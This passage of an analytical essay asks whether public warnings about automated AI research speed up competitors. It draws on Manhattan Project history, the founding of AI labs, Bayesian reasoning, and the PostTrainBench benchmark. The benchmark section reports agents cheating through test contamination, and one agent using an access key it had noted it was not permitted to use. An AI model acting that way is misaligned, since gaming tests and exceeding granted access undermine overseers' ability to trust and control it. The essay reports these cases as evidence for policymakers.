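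Szilárd also persuaded a physicist at Princeton to hold back a paper on what was later named plutonium. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had much the same idea that year without reading it. Perhaps the graphite figure was easier to protect because getting it required a difficult measurement, whereas a good physicist could reach the plutonium idea by thinking about reactors. A general warning about AI is closer to the plutonium idea, so keeping quiet about it may not delay a capable competitor for long.

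### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilárd also wanted governments to act. In July 1939 he and a fellow refugee, Eugene Wigner, drove out to see Albert Einstein, hoping he would help keep Belgium from selling uranium to Germany. An economist with access to the White House advised them to go to the president instead. Szilárd drafted a letter warning Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and Einstein signed it.

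*Are you really in a race?*, an essay about AI and the arms races of the last century, presents this letter as a tragedy. Scientists who dreaded nuclear weapons pressed the United States to build them because they believed Hitler was close behind or ahead. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a full programme because it would have taken three or four years and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The essay suggests that the scientists' advocacy and participation may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

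The essay's estimate assumes that Washington would not have spent so much without the scientists' urging and would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. Even if both assumptions are right, the letter itself had a much smaller effect. Roosevelt received it in October 1939 and appointed a committee, which remained almost inactive. In April 1940, the only response Szilárd could get about secrecy was that the physicists might organise their own censorship.

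A British report seems to have mattered more than Einstein's letter. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian explains that the report, finished in July 1941, concluded that a bomb could be built within a few years using about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The British shared it with American scientists, and Roosevelt gave his approval after a briefing in October. The report grew out of a calculation by two refugee physicists at Birmingham, so it would presumably have reached Washington without the letter.

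The fear of a German lead was reasonable when Szilárd wrote his warning. Plokhy judges that the Germans were ahead of everyone else in 1940, and Heisenberg himself stopped believing in a wartime German bomb only in 1941. By the time the warning went out of date, the American programme no longer depended on it. The Germans had a similar fear. Heisenberg later said that his government had become interested because of news that the American military was funding atomic research, although Washington had set aside no money for a bomb before the war.

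### A newspaper article and a silence

The clearest case of a public warning prompting work comes from the Soviet Union. On 5 May 1940 the New York Times ran a front-page article by William Laurence, a reporter who feared a Nazi bomb. He described uranium experiments at Columbia and wrote that Germany had ordered its scientists in the field to drop all other research. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, mailed the article to his father Vladimir, a leading Soviet mineralogist. Vladimir immediately urged the Soviet Academy of Sciences to explore for uranium, and by the end of July the academy had a special commission on uranium.

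We can trace Laurence's warning from him to a reader, and from the reader to an official decision, but his article seems only to have led to a commission some months early, without bringing a bomb much closer. Soviet physicists had been studying chain reactions since 1939. The commission's head rejected a proposal for a bomb in April 1941 because he thought practical uses were still distant, and two months later the German invasion stopped most of the work. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union still did not know in August 1945 where it would get its uranium.

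By then American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. From June 1940 a voluntary committee of scientists had been screening papers before journals printed them, which was essentially what Szilárd had wanted. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. He concluded, according to Scientific Russia's anniversary article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, and then to Stalin.

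There is only weak evidence that Flyorov's letter started the Soviet bomb project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet spies had obtained the British report in October 1941, but Moscow had done nothing with it. The Germans were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Holloway connects Stalin's order of September 1942 to later intelligence about German work. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg put more weight on intelligence about Britain and America. An archive's summary of a letter from Kurchatov to Beria credits both the spies and Soviet scientists. Flyorov's inference was correct, but it was probably only one of several influences.

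All of this led to a small wartime programme. Stalin turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way. Seeing the bomb used redirected Soviet effort far more than any article, letter or silence had.

Flyorov could learn something from the journals because papers that had appeared regularly suddenly stopped. Nobody could have inferred anything from Szilárd's silence in 1934, because nobody expected him to publish. Most outsiders who decide not to write about automated AI research are in Szilárd's position, and hardly anyone will notice their silence. But a laboratory that regularly publishes on a subject and then stops may give rivals a useful hint.

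### How fear of AI helped to found AI companies

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute and funded by the investor Peter Thiel. "Singularity" here means an intelligence explosion. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, mainly to meet Thiel. According to Business Insider, Hassabis then used Thiel's love of chess to win him over. Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

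The meeting helped DeepMind, but Thiel had not invested out of fear of AGI. At the previous year's summit, he had said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. Yudkowsky's warnings had helped create a circle in which rich people took AGI seriously, and some of them found the prospect attractive.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, also invested in DeepMind's later rounds. In a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he put his fund's final stake at about 1 per cent. Hassabis had been planning a career in AI since his twenties and might have found other backers, but few investors took AGI seriously in 2010, so losing Thiel could have delayed him considerably.

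Fear played a more direct part in the founding of OpenAI. In 2014 Bostrom, who had described the attention hazard three years earlier, published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. It became a best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Early in 2015 Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. He also described recursive self-improvement as "a powerful force" that made it hard to say whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away.

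That May, Altman emailed Elon Musk, who would co-found OpenAI with him. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn largely from their later lawsuit. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

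The email shows how a warning could lead someone to build the thing it warned about. Altman accepted that advanced AI was dangerous, but he believed that nobody could stop its development and that his group would handle it better than Google. Only the first of these beliefs came from Bostrom's argument. Competition began the day OpenAI announced itself, when Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

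The same emails contain an outside warning with a different effect. In January 2016 someone sent Musk a blog post arguing that it was dangerous to publish AI research openly, as OpenAI was then promising to do. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, answered that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, but he did not suggest slowing down. The warning may have strengthened the case for keeping technical details from careless rivals, but OpenAI also wanted to stay ahead of those rivals, which gave it another reason for secrecy.

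In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman had first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's founding, but not of DeepMind's. He also had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, one of his harshest critics, by crediting him with the opposite of what he wanted. The 2015 email is better evidence because Altman wrote it privately while he was deciding what to do. It supports the claim that fear of AI helped to start OpenAI, but it names Google as the rival and does not mention Yudkowsky.

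### Free publicity

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". Like the letter to Roosevelt, it combined a warning with a call for a national effort. He argued that AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that automating this work might produce a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. He warned that people could lose control of the resulting systems and that China could steal the laboratories' secrets. But he argued that the United States had to stay ahead, and he expected its government to take charge of building superintelligence.

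*Are you really in a race?* had warned about this kind of advocacy. It predicted that well-meaning people might convince themselves that a dangerous opponent was close to AGI and call for a sprint, perhaps costing 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, or about $84 billion. Aschenbrenner had recently worked at a developer, so developers probably learned little from his essay. Officials and investors had more to learn from it, and he started an investment firm named after it.

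The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the broadest charge against such forecasts. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), he argues that people who announced imminent AGI wanted to slow the companies down but instead gave them "essentially free publicity". He says that because these people seemed independent and had influence in Washington, they also helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. His main example is a clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who resisted the use of the company's models for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without human control. Marcus suggests that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, was so aggressive partly because of the hype.

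Marcus argues partly that the forecasts were badly wrong. He repeats a 2025 list of things language models could not do, including act autonomously in almost any domain. That claim no longer holds up well, given what OpenAI and Anthropic now report about their agents. But his charge about publicity doesn't depend on the forecasts being wrong, because an accurate forecast can attract money as well as an exaggerated one can.

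The link to government is harder to establish. Marcus himself says only "perhaps in part", and he names no official who changed course after reading a warning. The uses in dispute were surveillance and drones, which a defence department could want whether or not it had heard of AGI. The companies were also promoting their own technology to the same officials, so it is hard to tell whose claims influenced them.

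Defenders of the warnings can also reply that the results of larger models, popular products and the prospect of profit would have attracted the money anyway. There is good evidence that large companies were investing before most people had heard of superintelligence. Google paid $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book appeared, and Hodson reports that Larry Page, one of Google's founders, had said early in his career that he built the company solely to found an AI company. In November 2015 Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. A working system then brought publicity too, when DeepMind's Go-playing program beat a world champion in front of 280 million viewers.

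The reply is much stronger for recent years than for 2010. Google could buy DeepMind only because someone had funded it first, and most of its early money was £1.4 million from one enthusiast. In 2010 one introduction could decide whether a company got started, but an essay now would have to change many people's minds to noticeably affect OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments.

We can't estimate the size of today's hazard from these cases. Historians notice the article that reached Vernadsky, but hardly anyone records the articles that readers threw away, so the known cases probably make warnings look more influential than they usually are. They do show that the outsiders' fear had a basis. Laurence's article prompted some Soviet work in 1940, and fear of AI contributed to the decision to start OpenAI in 2015. In both cases the people who acted were not yet committed to the work, whereas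 the developers that have announced automated research as their goal already are.

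## The argument that outside warnings are now redundant

A newspaper article could prompt a search for uranium in 1940 because the Soviet officials who heard about it had not yet decided to look for any. OpenAI's managers can hardly learn from a professor's article that automated AI research might be worth pursuing. Neither can their rivals, who have heard as much from OpenAI. The redundancy argument extends this thought to outside warnings in general:

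1. An outside warning acts as an attention hazard only by changing what competitors believe about automated AI research, or how much attention they pay to it, and so how much effort they put into it.
2. Competitors already know from the developers that leading companies are pursuing automated AI research.
3. A further warning therefore changes neither their beliefs nor their effort.
4. So the marginal effect of a further warning, as an attention hazard, is close to zero.

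The "therefore" in the third line is doubtful. A company that knows OpenAI wants an automated researcher can still learn from a warning that the plan will probably work. Its managers may also know about the plan but give it little thought until something reminds them.

The argument applies only to warnings that repeat or reason from what developers have announced. An outsider who published a method for training better research agents would create an idea hazard or a data hazard. OpenAI's target dates would not make that publication redundant, because developers have kept most details of such methods private.

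### Kokotajlo's change of mind

The closest published debate is about what developers themselves should disclose. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted that the first company to build AGI would hide it for some months while using it to automate its own research. He guessed that the public typically learned of a new capability three to nine months after it first existed inside a company. He expected company leaders to lengthen that delay for fear of a public backlash, a government shutdown and competitors racing harder to catch up.

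Kokotajlo used to think that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals accelerate, but he had come to think they would be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expected the Chinese government to find out about the milestones no matter what the American public was told. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

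He concluded that people, especially company leaders and those in the White House, exaggerate the downsides of disclosure. He wanted companies to publish their best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they were using internally. He also wanted them to publish a safety case, their argument for why they are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it openly. He said he was not confident in any of this, least of all the particular policies.

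If Kokotajlo is right about rivals, outside warnings are little cause for concern. Rivals who ignore a milestone, which shows that something works, would presumably also ignore a warning, which usually suggests only that it might. His reason differs from the one in the redundancy argument, though. He thinks rivals have little effort left to add, which could be true even of a rival that had just learned something new.

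One commenter on the post doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If they don't, they could learn a lot from disclosure. The commenter expected Kokotajlo's measures to speed up other developers considerably by pointing them in the right research direction, helping them secure very large investments, and enabling distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

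A second commenter thought these were good reasons for a company not to disclose things voluntarily, but weaker reasons against a rule binding every company. The main question about such a rule was whether American companies would spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind. If they wouldn't, a closer race between them would do less harm than the first commenter feared. The second commenter also thought that investors and people in the industry probably "basically know what is happening" already, but that a wider response was harder to trigger because "without more credible sources you can just dismiss it as hype".

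The first commenter was sympathetic to this and agreed that more transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but was unsure whether sharing would speed up the whole field or slow it down by making secret algorithms less worth paying for. It might also be better for information to flow from reckless companies to careful ones but not the other way, in which case requiring careful companies to share everything would be a mistake.

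Most of the first commenter's fears do not apply to outside warnings. Nobody can distil a model from a newspaper article, and a general warning points to a research direction OpenAI has already named. But a warning can still help a company raise money, perhaps more easily than the company's own claims can, because investors expect companies to talk up their prospects.

Another reader of Kokotajlo's post doubted that secrecy could hide much, because progress had become almost predictable and everyone knew which problems needed solving next, such as longer tasks, memory and hallucinations. If this reader heard that a company was several months ahead, they would guess it was ahead on those problems. A competitor that can guess this much learns little from an announcement and even less from an outsider's comment on it.

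OpenAI's behaviour since then is some evidence that it was not very afraid of spurring rivals on. About six months after the post, it announced its two dates, and it later published a detailed progress report. If it had expected rivals to speed up a great deal in response, it would have had good reason to keep quiet. But OpenAI also needed investors for its $1.4 trillion of commitments, and it may have accepted some extra competition in exchange for their money.

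### What an announcement does to a rival's beliefs

To see how a warning can become redundant, suppose that before any announcement, the managers of a rival laboratory think there is a 30 per cent chance that a leading developer is putting major resources into automated AI research.

The developer then announces a target date. How far this should move the managers depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the announcement is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a developer that was really investing would make such an announcement 60 per cent of the time, and a developer that wasn't would make it 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is 6. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

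$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 6 \approx 2.57$$

Odds of 2.57 to 1 correspond to a probability of 72 per cent.

Now an outsider publishes a warning. If the outsider's only source is the announcement, the same article would have appeared whether or not the developer was bluffing. Because the managers have already seen the announcement, the article's likelihood ratio is 1, and their belief stays at 72 per cent. If the outsider had independent evidence, such as conversations with the developer's equipment suppliers, the ratio might be 1.3, which would raise the odds to about 3.34 to 1 and the probability to 77 per cent.

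A warning can therefore be redundant because it depends entirely on the announcement, or because the rival has already acted. Suppose its managers had decided to move a team to automated research as soon as they were more than half sure that the claim was true. The announcement made them sure enough, and they moved the team. If independent evidence later raises their confidence from 72 to 77 per cent, they have no further decision to make.

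This second kind of redundancy is less certain, because the outsider doesn't know the threshold. If it were 75 per cent, the team would have acted only after the warning. With many companies, some thresholds are likely to fall between 72 and 77 per cent. If twenty companies had thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, a rise from 72 to 77 per cent would prompt about one of them to act.

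Frontier developers are probably much more than 72 per cent sure of the claim. A rival that has read OpenAI's progress report and Kavukcuoglu's interview might be 99 per cent sure that leading developers are investing heavily. Independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would then raise its confidence only to 99.2 per cent. Outsiders can therefore tell a frontier developer almost nothing new about whether others are pursuing automated research.

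### Ideas that everyone knows but few think about

This arithmetic applies only if the rival's managers notice when two articles rest on the same announcement, and real managers may not. If ten articles all repeat OpenAI's announcement, and the managers mistake each for independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, the odds rise almost fourteenfold and their belief goes from 72 to 97 per cent. They may act on this added confidence even though the articles gave them no new information.

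Bostrom thought that further discussion of an idea can do harm even after the idea is public, because it makes the idea more salient. He added that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of its potential. People who cannot judge an idea for themselves may reasonably rely on such signs. But buzz measures only how many people are discussing an idea, and they may all be responding to the same press release.

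His point applies best to people who are still choosing between ideas, like the adversary in his example. OpenAI has already chosen to put automated research ahead of mathematics. Another article saying that automated research could be powerful would hardly alert OpenAI to an option it had overlooked.

Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are racing as hard as they can seems to be about their total effort, but an attention hazard can also change how they divide that effort. A committed company with every chip in use could still respond to a warning by moving some chips from robotics to research agents, much as OpenAI's researchers moved computing power to other models when the company restricted Astra. A company that already puts automated research first has less to move, though.

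The presentation of an idea can matter as well. Bostrom describes an "evocation hazard", in which a vivid account sets off a psychological reaction that a dry account of the same thing would not. AI 2027, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published about half a year before OpenAI named its dates, is a good candidate. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's Kevin Frazier that it was about 50 pages long and gave the authors' best guess at each point of what would happen next. In the story, companies automate AI research in 2027, which leads to an intelligence explosion.

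OpenAI has announced a target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but AI 2027 lets readers picture how events might unfold, including a race between the United States and China. Some readers will finish it wanting the race to stop, but others may want their own country to win. OpenAI's announcement does not answer the worry that AI 2027 could encourage a race, because that reaction comes from the story and not from the fact that companies are trying to automate AI research.

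Trying to suppress such stories could easily make things worse. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An organised effort to stop outsiders from discussing automated research would probably get more press coverage than most of their articles do.

### Investors, governments and smaller firms

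The redundancy argument is about competitors, but other groups can also add to the effort put into automated research. Investors decide how much money the laboratories have. Governments can fund a national programme, or give a favoured company land, electricity and contracts. Small firms with few chips of their own can still develop methods that larger firms adopt. Each of these groups may have missed the developers' announcements, or noticed them and drawn no conclusion.

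Investors matter most for Kokotajlo's claim about racing. How hard a company can race depends on its money, chips and staff, and the first two depend heavily on what investors believe. If a warning persuades investors that automated research will arrive soon, companies already racing as hard as they can would be able to race harder. Money might well be limiting OpenAI, given how much more infrastructure it expects to need.

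It's unclear how many investors still need persuading. The second commenter under Kokotajlo's post thought that investors basically knew, and the $500 million behind Recursive Superintelligence suggests that some did. Specialist technology funds have surely heard the news. A pension fund that has never considered the subject might learn something from a warning, but it would probably ask a specialist before investing, and the specialist could have told it the same thing. A single article would therefore probably have little effect on investment, and an essay that investors pass around would have more.

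Governments are a harder case. Kokotajlo thinks China will use spies to learn what American developers are doing. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an interview he gave in September 2025, he calls it highly plausible that China will steal a frontier model's weights from an American company. A government capable of that could certainly learn of publicly announced targets, but it might not act on what it learned. The Manhattan Project, Kokotajlo's own example, shows this. Moscow at first ignored the British report that its spies had obtained, and the Soviet programme stayed small until Hiroshima.

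So a government may have all the relevant facts in its files while the people who control its budget pay no attention to them. A striking article could bring the facts to those people, much as Laurence's article reached the Soviet Academy of Sciences. China's leaders may already be paying close attention, in which case the article would make no difference to them. But we can't infer that they are paying attention just because their spies are competent.

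Governments that do take a warning seriously may respond in different ways. Kokotajlo imagines company leaders telling the president that their technology is extremely dangerous and powerful, that China must not get it, and that they need help with security. The president then helps keep the secret and regards any whistleblower as a traitor. In this scenario, the company uses a true claim about AI's danger to shield itself from scrutiny. An outside warning that stressed the danger but said little about what to do could make officials more receptive to such a pitch.

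Smaller firms pose less of a problem. Those that work on language models follow OpenAI closely, and their engineers use coding agents every day, so they already have a good idea of what automation can do. A warning might surprise a firm in another business, but the firm couldn't do much in response without chips and specialist staff. The main exception is a company with plenty of money and computing power that has so far used them for something else. Few such companies exist, though one of them could make a real difference.

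### Whether rivals believe the boast

Even a frontier developer that knows its rivals are pursuing automated research may doubt that they will succeed. OpenAI's announcement is much better evidence of its intentions than of its chances of success, because a company might set an ambitious target whether or not it was on course to meet it.

Suppose the rival's managers thought there was a 30 per cent chance that automated research would work within two years. If the announcement was one and a half times as likely if that claim was true as if it was false, their belief would rise to 39 per cent. An independent expert's warning, with a ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.5, would then raise it to about 46 per cent. The warning could therefore add more than six points to a rival's belief that others would succeed, even though it barely changed the rival's 99 per cent belief that others were trying. For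 a company deciding how many chips to commit, whether others will succeed is at least as important as whether they are trying.

The second commenter's remark about hype may therefore apply to OpenAI's competitors too. If legislators discount what OpenAI says because it has something to sell, a competitor's managers may do the same, since they know especially well how a company decides what to tell investors. A credible outsider who confirms OpenAI's claims for legislators also confirms them for those managers, so corroboration can add to the hazard as well as to the benefit.

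But competitors have other ways to find out. They can hire OpenAI's former staff, within the limits of confidentiality agreements, or give their own researchers similar agents and see how much faster the work goes. Google DeepMind had been using AI systems to help its researchers design models, so it could judge without outside advice whether they were capable of this. Legislators can't run such experiments, so they are likely to learn more from corroboration than a frontier developer would, though a laboratory that hasn't tried the approach might learn nearly as much.

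How much an outside warning tells legislators or competitors depends on what the outsider has checked. A professor's opinion that OpenAI's dates are plausible deserves more weight if the professor's earlier forecasts have come true. Measurements from an evaluator who has tested the system are more useful to legislators than such an opinion, but they may also be more useful to a competitor deciding whether to copy the approach.

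### Harmless and useless

One objection to the redundancy argument is that if everyone already knows that developers are automating their own research, a warning about it is useless as well as harmless. Someone who defends an article by saying that it tells nobody anything new is also giving a good reason not to write it, because a warning can do good only by changing what somebody believes, attends to or does.

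A defender of warnings also has to consider both the good and the harm that drawing attention to the subject can do. Repetition that keeps the subject in front of investors may also keep it in front of voters and legislators. If Bostrom is right that discussing an already public idea can still do harm, discussing it can presumably also do good.

The reply is correct if a warning's readers are all equally well informed, but in practice they are not. Suppose a frontier developer is 99 per cent sure that its competitors are investing heavily in automated research. A legislator starts at 30 per cent and treats OpenAI's announcement as a sales pitch, giving it a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which raises the legislator's belief to 34 per cent. An expert they both trust then investigates independently and confirms the investment, with a likelihood ratio of 3. This warning barely changes the developer's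 belief, from 99 to 99.7 per cent, but raises the legislator's from 34 to 61 per cent.

This fits the second commenter's point about credible sources. It also suggests that a careful outsider should favor briefing a legislative committee, whose members may not know the facts, over speaking at a machine learning conference, where most people already know them and some might go on to build the systems.

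Informing more people may not do good. The first commenter under Kokotajlo's post estimated a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would, on balance, make companies' spending on safety worse, because of public relations, legal and economic questions. A company could respond to public anger by spending its safety budget on whatever had embarrassed it most recently. Even at 20 per cent, pressure would be much more likely to help or make no difference.

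New evidence isn't redundant either, but it is the only thing that could revive the hazard of encouraging competitors to invest more. An outsider who shows that a company's monitoring fails to catch rogue agents gives legislators something to act on and competitors little reason to invest more. Showing that the company's agents have made research five times faster also gives legislators something to act on, but it gives competitors a strong reason to invest. Novelty alone therefore doesn't determine whether a warning does more good than harm.

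Someone who issues a warning can also draw a different conclusion from a fact that everyone accepts. Pachocki had concluded that, because companies were competing, OpenAI must pursue recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier. Kokotajlo agreed that the race was happening anyway, but concluded that companies must not run it in secret. Introducing their September 2025 interview, Luisa Rodriguez described his position as being that a safe outcome needs urgent international coordination and transparency.

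Kokotajlo's argument for this is mostly about who makes the decisions. He expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for judging whether the most advanced AI systems are trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials to decide which of their concerns to take seriously. He compares this to the physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did some calculations, argued about them and decided the test was safe. He expects equally important arguments in an AGI project, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation". He estimates that letting outsiders examine the models and the safety case would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

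This argument could be new even to a legislator who already believed everything in OpenAI's announcements, because it concerns who should check the company's work, not whether the work is happening. A competitor would learn almost nothing from it about how to build an automated researcher, but might learn that disclosure rules were becoming more likely and hurry to finish some of its work before they took effect. That would be a drawback of warning people, though OpenAI's own call for mandatory tracking of progress could lead a company to hurry for the same reason.

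## Outside statements that would still tell competitors something new

An article that only repeats OpenAI's target dates gives competitors little new information, but outsiders also publish forecasts, test results and code. Whether such work adds to the hazard depends on what it reveals. It might show that automated AI research is possible, that a particular rival is serious about it, when people expect it, which methods work, or how much it speeds up research. Developers have spoken openly about some of these but said almost nothing about others.

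| What a statement can reveal | What developers have already published | What an outsider could add |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | Agents do much of the coding and some of the experiments, while people choose the direction | Independent tests, especially of whether AI can invent new methods |
| A rival is serious | OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both said so | Almost nothing about them, more about companies that keep quiet |
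| When it is expected | OpenAI's target of March 2028 and Jack Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 | Well-argued earlier dates |
| Which methods work | Very little, apart from Anthropic's account of some safety research | Code, training data and designs for research agents |
| How large the speedup is | Hours of running time, lines of code and a staff poll | A controlled measurement |

The last two rows matter most to an engineer, and developers have published least about them.

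### Warnings, dates and lists of tasks

A professor who warns that companies could lose control of self-improving AI reveals at most that such systems are possible and that companies want them, both of which competitors can learn from better sources.

AI 2027 revealed more than that when Kokotajlo and others published it, because it gave a date. OpenAI had not yet announced its own, and Kokotajlo had worked there, so a rival might reasonably have wondered what he knew. OpenAI's later announcement was a better source on its plans. A rival planning around March 2028 could still conclude from the scenario's earlier date that it had less time than it thought, but that effect has probably faded too, since Clark has publicly given a 30 per cent chance of full automation by the end of 2027.

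Epoch AI's list of six research stages, from deciding what to do to communicating the result, carries almost no hazard by itself, because any research manager could write one. Adding how much of each stage agents do makes the list informative, because it shows where people are still slowing the work and where a better agent would be most valuable. OpenAI added this information for its own agents and published the result. Epoch AI, as an outsider, had supplied only the categories, which could also help legislators if every company reported in the same terms.

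### What PostTrainBench measures

A benchmark can tell competitors much more than a list of tasks. After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a language model is usually bad at following instructions. Post-training is the further training that turns it into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work without human help. Each agent got a small model that had not yet been post-trained (a "base" model), a test on which to improve it, internet access, and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The agent had to find or make its own training data, write the code, run the training and submit a finished model.

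Four base models and seven tests made 28 tasks. The tests covered mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. To combine them, Rank and colleagues compared the base models' average score on each test, $b_i$, with the average score of the official versions, $h_i$, which the models' makers had post-trained themselves. The weight of test $i$ is

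$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{h_i - b_i}$$

A test counts for more if official post-training raised scores on it only a little. Competition mathematics, where the official versions gained 27.5 points, counts about three times as much as calling software functions, where they gained 83.5.

On this scale the base models scored 7.5 per cent and the official versions 51.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9 per cent. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2. Clark reported in *Import AI 468* that by August a start-up called Intology had reached 44.7 per cent with Locus, its software for turning language models into researchers. Locus ran on Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1 without it. Clark guessed that an AI system would beat the official versions' 51.1 per cent before the end of 2026.

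The early part of this rise is less impressive than it looks. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily, because base models often lose points by answering in the wrong format. Showing the base models a few worked examples, with no training, raised their score to 18.1. Going much higher probably takes harder techniques, such as reinforcement learning or distillation from a stronger model, so the progress since March is more interesting. The benchmark's team also revised it in July to make cheating harder, so the March and August scores may not be strictly comparable.

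The official versions aren't a simple measure of human skill at the same task, either. Their makers used thousands of chip-hours on each and needed one model that could do everything, whereas an agent submits a separate model for each test. This helps explain how one agent got Google's Gemma model to 89 per cent at calling software functions, when Google's own version scored 67. Intology also ran a variant with over 4,000 hours of H100 time and scored 51.6 per cent. The company says that beat the official version of one of the four models, Qwen3-1.7B. An agent that passes 51.1 per cent will have shown that it can train small specialists very well, but not that it can build a general assistant.

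### A test becomes a goal

Rank and colleagues hoped that PostTrainBench would help people track the automation of AI research and study its risks, and it has done some of both. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March, also cheated most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs for contamination, such as training on test material. Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with an OpenAI access key it had been given for another purpose. After several hours of failed training runs, it used the key anyway. These findings give legislators a reason to worry about unsupervised research agents but give competitors little help in building them. OpenAI has since included a shorter version of the benchmark in its system card for GPT-5.6, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks.

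But engineers can also try to raise the score. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, list five earlier projects that did so by giving agents better tools and routines. Their team, from three universities and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, instead trained the models themselves to be better at post-training. They converted research papers and existing tests into 281 practice tasks, had stronger models attempt them, and kept only the attempts that avoided common mistakes and improved the result. Training on these attempts raised one model's PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0 per cent, slightly above the 27.8 per cent they measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best agent they tested, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 36.4 per cent on a weaker chip than the benchmark prescribes. They published their code and data.

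Besides the score, Gao and colleagues used logs on the PostTrainBench website to find datasets that other models had used, which they downloaded before testing agents. Publishing those logs lets outsiders check for cheating, but it also shows engineers what successful agents did. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page republishes the leaderboard along with the software used with each model. The choice of software can greatly affect the score. In March, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 per cent with OpenAI's software and 7.7 per cent with an open-source alternative. A company can learn from this that it may get much more research out of a model it already has by changing the software around it. Clark drew a similar lesson from Locus.

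Intology also benefited because, according to the company, the benchmark's makers verified its results and checked them for cheating. Investors who would have discounted a start-up's own claims have good reason to believe a score that independent academics have confirmed.

It is unclear how much of this work would have happened without PostTrainBench. Intology's stated purpose is to automate research, and ByteDance has obvious reasons to want better models. Frontier developers probably gain least from another benchmark because they already have their own tests, as Anthropic's published results show. Smaller companies gain more because they don't have to design a benchmark themselves and can see how they compare with others. PostTrainBench may also have influenced what researchers worked on, since Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their practice tasks mainly resemble those in the benchmark.

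Training models for a test also makes its scores a less reliable warning. The model that Gao and colleagues trained did well on the kinds of test best represented in its practice tasks, but worse on competition mathematics and creative writing. *RSI-Prime* (2026), another project that trains models to train models, discloses that its training material overlapped with the benchmark's programming test. A legislator who sees the scores climb may think that AI research in general is becoming automated, when part of the rise comes from practice at this particular task. Developers of such a benchmark could give engineers less to copy by publishing scores and cheating rates but showing the detailed logs only to trusted checkers, though fewer people could then verify the scores.

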